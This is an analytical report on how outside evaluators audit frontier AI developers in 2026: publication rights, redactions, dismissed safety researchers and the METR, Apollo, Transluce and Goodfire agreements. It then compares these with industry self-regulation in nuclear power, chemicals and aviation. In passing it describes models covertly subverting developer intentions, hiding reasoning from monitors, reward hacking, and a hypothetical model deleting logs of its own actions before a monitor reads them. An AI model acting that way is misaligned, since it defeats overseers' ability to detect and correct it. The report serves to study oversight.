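Both organisations accepted these terms. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they never intended the pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public. A detailed account of how to get past a monitor would help an attacker, and perhaps a future model that learned from it.

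But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the sentence "OpenAI removed two passages for security reasons." If evaluators have no right to publish such a sentence, readers can't tell a complete summary from one whose most important finding was removed.

METR and Redwood did disclose the restriction, which helps because readers know that the absence of a notice doesn't mean the summary is complete. The two groups also said they expected more transparency in future work.

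METR published the summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. That was a reasonable time for OpenAI to patch the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, which it says it has done. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so readers have only OpenAI's word that they work. A better contract would let the evaluators test each fix and publish the result, with or without the technical details.

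### Lost access and lawsuits

A developer can punish an evaluator without interfering with its report, and the easiest way is not to invite it back. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that this was retaliation, because the developer doesn't have to give a reason and may have several. The evaluator may therefore be careful in advance, as the Hugging Face investigators admitted they had been in some of their judgement calls.

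A lawsuit can hurt an evaluator even if the developer loses. In 2023 X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. X sought millions of dollars over how the group had gathered data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, after eight months of legal work that X could afford far more easily than the group could. The judge found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff would be in a similar position if a frontier developer sued it.

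A promise not to sue over good-faith findings would reduce the risk of legal retaliation. Protection against lost access is harder to write into a contract, since no developer will promise to employ one evaluator forever. But a developer can promise not to end a project early because of a finding, and to give written reasons if it does end one early. An evaluator could also publish a list of the models it asked to test but was refused access to, so that others could look for patterns in the refusals.

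### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees who help an evaluator can also face retaliation. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Nobody disputes these facts, but the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

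Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

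Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers say in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang says OpenAI had pushed out others before them in suspicious circumstances.

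OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company claims that the breach went beyond what the letter describes. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. It has not said publicly what information was involved or who received it.

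The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI may have dismissed the researchers over what they told evaluators, as two of them say, and those disclosures may also have broken its rules, as OpenAI says. To judge whether the company treated them fairly, an outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and how it had handled similar cases, none of which is public. Neither retaliation nor a serious leak has been established.

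Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, so the worst version of that fear didn't come true. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. According to CNBC, Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, though this is a second-hand account from a party to the dispute. Still, a researcher who remained at OpenAI would know that the company had dismissed METR's main contact but not what he had done wrong, so staying quiet would be the safe choice even if OpenAI had acted properly.

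A developer can prevent some of this by writing down, before the evaluator arrives, what employees may discuss with it and whom to ask when they are unsure. If the developer later disciplines someone over such a conversation, it could give its reasons in writing and let a person outside management review them. These steps would also protect real secrets, because employees would no longer have to guess which details they could share.

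### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Many researchers who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They open an ordinary account and try to get the public model to misbehave, which often breaks the terms of service. The developer can then close the account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to such researchers.

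Under the legal promise, developers agree not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. Under the technical promise, they agree not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research. Developers would struggle to tell a researcher from a criminal by the prompts alone, since both may ask a model for help with a cyberattack. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest having an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers before they start, or giving suspended researchers a fair and open appeals process. Independent vetting would also stop developers from giving access only to friendly researchers.

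The proposal is modeled on a practice in computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Longpre and colleagues found that existing promises often did not cover research on a model's harmful or biased answers. A researcher who broke into a developer's server and reported the weakness might have more protection than one who showed that its chatbot gave dangerous advice.

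Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support, but American law still has no general safe harbour of this kind, so researchers' protection depends mainly on what each developer chooses to promise. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt such research from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main obstacles were terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption wouldn't remove. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing and may not cover tests of what a chatbot says. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) renewed the call for a safe harbour and proposed a standard way to report flaws.

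A safe harbour also wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model or a developer's records. It would protect people who can test without the developer's invitation, and they are best placed to contradict an embedded evaluator that has grown too lenient.

### The narrowest power for each concern

Developers have good reasons to read a report before publication. METR, which has more experience with this process than most evaluators, considers it very reasonable for developers to check for sensitive intellectual property. It also argues that developers share more technical detail when they can trust an evaluator to keep it confidential. Developers' main concerns don't require a right to approve the whole report.

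To correct factual errors, a developer needs only to review the report before it is published. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about its sabotage report, and some of the answers led METR to withdraw criticisms or treat them as less serious. METR kept the final say and marked several of these changes in its published review, so readers could see that private information had changed its mind. If the two sides still disagree, the developer can publish a reply.

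Unpatched flaws justify delaying publication until a fixed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days for a repair before it publishes the details. A flaw in an AI model may take longer to fix because retraining can create new problems. The contract could allow one extension, with a public note that a serious flaw has not been fixed. Without a deadline, the developer would have less reason to hurry and could postpone the report indefinitely.

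Trade secrets are the hardest case. The developer must be able to remove specific facts, such as a training method, possibly before the evaluator understands why they are valuable. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would allow such redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a November agreement that rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such a rule is hard to enforce if the developer decides what counts as confidential. A neutral reader chosen in advance by both sides could settle disputes within a few days.

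Sometimes stating a conclusion would reveal confidential information. If an evaluator thinks that an unusual training method taught a model to deceive people, it can't explain this without describing the method. It could still report that it considers the risk of deception high and that the developer has redacted the explanation. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but that is better than not getting the warning.

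The contract should also set a default for information it doesn't cover. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. The developer then has to justify each cut, whereas under a typical confidentiality agreement the evaluator has to ask permission to publish each fact, and the developer can block an awkward one by not replying.

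## What the evaluation agreements of 2026 allow

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Anthropic pledged to give evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match this. According to Reuters, OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

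OpenAI also published principles for outside assessments that month. Under these principles, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, while developers may protect sensitive information.

These promises left a lot to negotiate. Amodei's promise covers key findings, but perhaps not the evidence behind them. "Employee-level access" could mean the access of a senior researcher on the training team or that of someone in marketing. OpenAI's principles, at least in Reuters' summary, don't settle what happens when a finding depends on information the developer wants to protect.

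### The negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

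Neither reply flatly contradicts the two sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and a developer with a broad right to redact doesn't need to approve the full text. OpenAI's account of its standard practice doesn't fit its summer pilot with METR and Redwood, which CNA reported could not independently disclose redactions. But Reuters' sources are anonymous and were describing private talks, so the terms the parties later announced are better evidence of each company's position.

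On 14 October METR published its own proposal. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### The five agreements compared

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had published its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo also announced its terms. Mowshowitz quotes them, and UA.News summarises them in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In the table, "unclear" marks a point that these and other published accounts don't settle.

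| Agreement | Scope | Duration and staff | Access | Contact with employees | Payment | Redaction | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; duration unclear | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No fee | Narrow categories; METR can dispute cuts in public | Public objection; internal route unclear |
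| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a review of monitoring is under discussion | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | No fee | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Six people for four months; start date unclear | Agreed models, periods and questions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Unclear |
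| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; number of staff unclear | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | Models' internal workings | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

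The "no fee" entries for METR rest on its general ban on company money, which also appears on METR's *Featured Research* page.

METR has considerable freedom in its first assessment at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, so OpenAI can't steer it towards easy tests. OpenAI chose the run, but its largest is hardly an easy one to be tested on. The second assessment, of how well OpenAI monitors its models, is only a preliminary agreement.

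Transluce's six weeks amount to about 30 weekdays, some of which it will lose to Christmas and New Year. That is still more than the 20 working days that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs, and far more than the four that SecureBio had with Astra.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to have a possible buyer as a client. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will be weaker public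 evidence of their safety than the other three assessments unless Goodfire can publish an unwelcome finding without OpenAI's permission.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluator. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's.

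METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its placement there is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Biology is an unusually sensitive subject, but Anthropic could redact particular passages, as it does with METR, without approving the whole review.

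Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Starting an unfamiliar evaluator on a small task is sensible, since the developer can find out whether it keeps secrets and understands the models. But the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because the company it is reviewing decides whether to expand its access and rights. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for that decision in advance. If it doesn't, outsiders can still watch what happens to an evaluator after a harsh review.

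Accounts of METR's access also differ on model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. A later version describes customer data, privileged information and model architecture as "off limits". If METR can see the architecture but not describe it, METR can still use it to judge the risk. But if METR can't see it, METR could miss, for example, a new design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor.

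### Apollo and the attestation rule

Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims cover much more than a test of a finished model would, so Apollo's access includes training data, intermediate checkpoints, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

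OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

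Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information in an attestation or Apollo has evidence of its own. Suppose an engineer mentions that his team retrained a model five times until its deceptive reasoning disappeared. Apollo could look for the five rounds in the training records and publish what it found. If those records fell outside the agreed period, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

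Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer might be repeating a rumour or have misunderstood his colleagues' work, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. The right to report a refusal is also valuable because it lets readers know that a question went unanswered.

But a request for attestation could expose a source. If only four people knew about the five rounds of retraining, OpenAI could guess who had told Apollo. Employees have more reason to worry about this after the October dismissals, whatever the truth about them. It is also unclear how much Apollo can reveal when OpenAI declines to attest. Readers would learn much less from "OpenAI would not confirm a statement about training" than from "OpenAI would not say how often it retrained the model after seeing signs of deception".

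### Transluce's two reports

Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). It will have privileged access to a few models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, and can read their raw chains of thought. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts, and documentation for safety cases, which are a developer's evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

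Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

If Transluce asks for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how these decisions affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to approve requests and lets readers see what access the evaluator was refused, which is seldom disclosed in evaluations.

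### If an evaluator found serious misbehaviour

Suppose an evaluator finds transcripts proving that an unreleased model, already in use inside the company, deletes records of its own actions before a monitor can read them. An employee says that managers had seen the same behaviour a month earlier and carried on.

The developer would probably hear about this first under all five agreements, since it hosts the evaluators or reads their reports before publication. The agreements differ greatly in what everyone else would learn.

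If Anthropic's model deleted records and managers knew, METR could tell the public, because Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. Anthropic could still redact some material, such as customers' names in the transcripts. Its right to redact privileged information could be a bigger problem, because if its lawyers had led the internal inquiry into the deletions, much of the evidence about what managers knew might be privileged. METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. The published accounts don't make clear how long Anthropic may take to review a report, whether METR has a direct route to the board, or whether METR needs someone to confirm what an employee said before repeating it.

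Apollo could publish the finding about the model if the model and the period were on its agreed list. The finding would fall under the third of Apollo's four claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI could redact the transcripts, and Apollo could tell readers how much the redaction weakened the case. The remark about managers would need support from an attestation or a document that showed the same thing. Apollo plans to cover internal use in the second of its two reports, so readers might wait months. It is unclear whether Apollo could warn the board or the public sooner.

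Transluce would have to keep the result out of its public report if the model was internal-only. The board committee would receive it in full and could ask managers what they had known. The public might learn that OpenAI's restrictions had affected Transluce's conclusions, but not that a model was destroying evidence. Transluce could try to reproduce the behaviour in a released model and publish that finding instead.

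It is also unclear whether releasing a model would lift this restriction, or what would happen to results on a model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI may never release some of the models it develops. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that it didn't intend to put into production. Under Transluce's terms, METR and Redwood's report on that attack could have covered only the minority of agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

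METR might also find the deletions through its OpenAI assessment, if the model came from the run METR is examining. In its announcement, OpenAI presents public reporting as a purpose of all these assessments, but it is unclear what METR could publish over the company's objection. Goodfire's researchers would tell researchers at OpenAI, who might be able to fix the model quickly. Whether the public and the board found out would depend on terms that neither company has spelled out.

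### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators because employees can tell them what they are missing.

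Slack messages also have an advantage over interviews as evidence. Staff wrote them at the time and for one another, so an evaluator can see what they thought before they knew anyone outside would ask. But the messages also contain gossip, personal matters and unrelated secrets. OpenAI could address this by giving evaluators access only to the channels relevant to an assessment.

Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and valuable questions, but he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. The one-page accord required much less than the pledge, since it did not specify how independent reviews should work.

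OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved, and can ask the company to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

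The industry has no agreed standard, as OpenAI says, but OpenAI could have built on the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum had published two months earlier. More than 200 researchers had signed them by mid-October. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, had also shown in October that it could offer METR broader access than OpenAI was offering anyone. OpenAI can fairly say that its assessors will see sensitive material, but calling their access employee-like is unreasonable when they need permission to talk to most of the staff.

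Even with broader access, an evaluation team may be too small to review all the material. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell was commenting from outside and his company sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigators also had too much to read and had to leave most of it to AI agents. A narrow question can help a small team, provided that the developer didn't narrow it to avoid trouble.

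### Why evaluators accepted these terms

Transluce's main reason for working inside OpenAI is to get information that outside evaluators have generally not been able to see. It describes the pilot as a first step. The two organizations plan to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader, deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Apollo likewise calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

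Transluce took a reasonable risk in accepting OpenAI's terms. An evaluator that refused them would learn nothing about the models, and OpenAI could hire one with lower standards. Transluce also limits the harm a bad agreement could do by publishing the terms and using the AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. It says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency and oversight, and that it will keep investing in fully public research.

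The danger is that this first step becomes the normal arrangement. OpenAI gets much of the public credit for outside scrutiny as soon as it announces an agreement, so it may feel little pressure to improve the terms. Evaluators also lose bargaining power once they have hired staff and made plans around continued access. The 2027 agreement with Transluce should show whether the first step led to better terms. These would include access to more internal records and permission to publish at least the main findings on internal-only models.

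### The first reports

When Mowshowitz reviewed the agreements on 28 November, none of the assessments that OpenAI had announced that month had produced a public report, and Transluce's had not started.

METR has published more on Anthropic, including reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). The first review appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the new agreement, and METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports under other arrangements, so that review is weak evidence of whether the new terms work.

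METR published a longer, more revealing report this autumn on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

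Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews' predefined scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

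According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report. That is much broader than the right Anthropic described on 15 October. METR's work had been under way for months, so older terms may have applied, but the published accounts don't make this clear. If the October terms did apply, Anthropic's "narrowly defined" redactions can remove most of the evidence behind a report.

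METR's conclusions stayed in the report, though they were uncomfortable for Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A company determined to hide bad news would have wanted to block such a conclusion, but news of rapid progress can also please investors, so the report doesn't clearly show whether Anthropic would let METR publish a purely damaging finding. METR did publish its key findings, which fits the wording of Amodei's pledge, but readers have to take most of the evidence on trust.

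## Safety schemes run by industry in other fields

Each of the 2026 agreements binds one developer and one evaluator. Companies in some other dangerous industries have set up joint schemes to inspect their whole industry, and AI developers now plan something similar. In an industry-run scheme, the firms under inspection control the rules, the inspectors or the sanctions. Private staff also do the checking in delegated regulation, but the state assigns the work and keeps the legal power to overrule them.

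The nuclear and chemical schemes in the table are industry-run, while the aircraft scheme is delegated. German boiler inspection began as industry-run, but its successors also do delegated work, such as checking medical devices.

| Scheme | Who inspects | Who sees the findings | What happens to a firm that fails | Who stands behind the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plants | Industry institute, with staff from other plants | Members, one insurer and, on limited terms, the regulator | Pressure from other chief executives; possibly dearer insurance | A regulator that can close the plant |
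| Responsible Care (chemicals), before 2005 | Each company assesses itself | The trade association | An offer of help; expulsion in theory | Nobody with a duty to enforce the code |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Boeing, and the regulator if they tell it | The regulator can refuse approval or ground the aircraft | The aviation regulator |
| PIP breast implants | A private certifier that the manufacturer chose and paid | The manufacturer and the certifier | It loses the certificate it needs to sell in Europe | National health regulators |

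### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission said that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough and that the industry should police higher standards itself. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

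INPO sends teams of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities to visit nuclear plants. The teams were visiting each plant about every 17 months when GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO has no legal authority over the plants. It sets objectives and lets each utility decide how to meet them.

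The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why utilities listened to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another serious accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in the United States, so each company had a stake in how safely the country's worst plant was run. INPO gave every plant a confidential rating from 1 to 5 and discussed the ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, where those with poor ratings had to face their peers.

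Reactor owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under American law, they must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is an outspoken critic of the regulator, but Camacho also reports that insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

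The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, could see INPO's evaluations only under restrictions. From August 1990, its resident inspectors had to read each report and check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem, but they could not keep a copy or use the report as a basis for regulatory action.

Plants ran better after INPO's creation. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident, and more than 90% in the three years before the article. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and utilities earn more when their plants run. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

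Claims Journal credits private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, rather than federal authority or penalties. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that federal authority mattered too. For years, INPO had urged the plant's owner to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its management had failed, and the company's two most senior executives left in early 1988.

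The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was not always a strict regulator. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight complained that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any change. Some of those decisions may have been right, since further study can show that a risk is small. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the industry, reviewed 14 special inspections that the NRC launched in 2010 after troubling events and security shortcomings. It concluded that many of the events happened because owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated known problems. Regular visits by the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did not prevent the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant either.

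The scheme also allowed the regulator to do less. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO had found no evidence by 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 public safety notices, including one about faulty pressure-relief valves, because INPO had already warned utilities privately. It issued about 180 others in that time, so the public missed roughly one in 16.

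This question has come up again in 2026. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hopes to join, Aalo Atomics says it is too early to commit fully, and two others say only that membership is possible. If the NRC inspects less because it relies on INPO, it could weaken the regulatory threat that helped make INPO strong, just as companies with no experience of the scheme enter the industry.

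### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy.

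*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should have in place but set no pollution targets. A company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

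To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used a public register in which American factories must report their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility based on its size and industry. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and expected pollution.

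Companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors, and they improved more slowly afterwards. From 1990, the yearly reduction in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points at non-members but only about 2 points at members. One possible reason is that membership made dirty companies look respectable, which relieved some of the public pressure on them to change.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference in relative performance was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The study didn't measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered.

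A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), supports the harsher reading. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the kinds of company that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The industry said the early research was out of date. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks. From 2005, every member had to get outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that his research with Lenox helped the industry's self-regulation programme achieve its promise.

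Third-party certification doesn't seem to have reduced pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Certifiers check whether a company has a suitable management system, but a company can have one and still pollute. An AI evaluator that checks only whether a developer has a safety policy and follows its procedures could likewise miss a dangerous model.

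### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of American airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees once answered to the FAA, which appointed them. In 2009 Boeing began choosing them itself and had them answer to its own managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role by the time of the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

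Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a bad reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. That year Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

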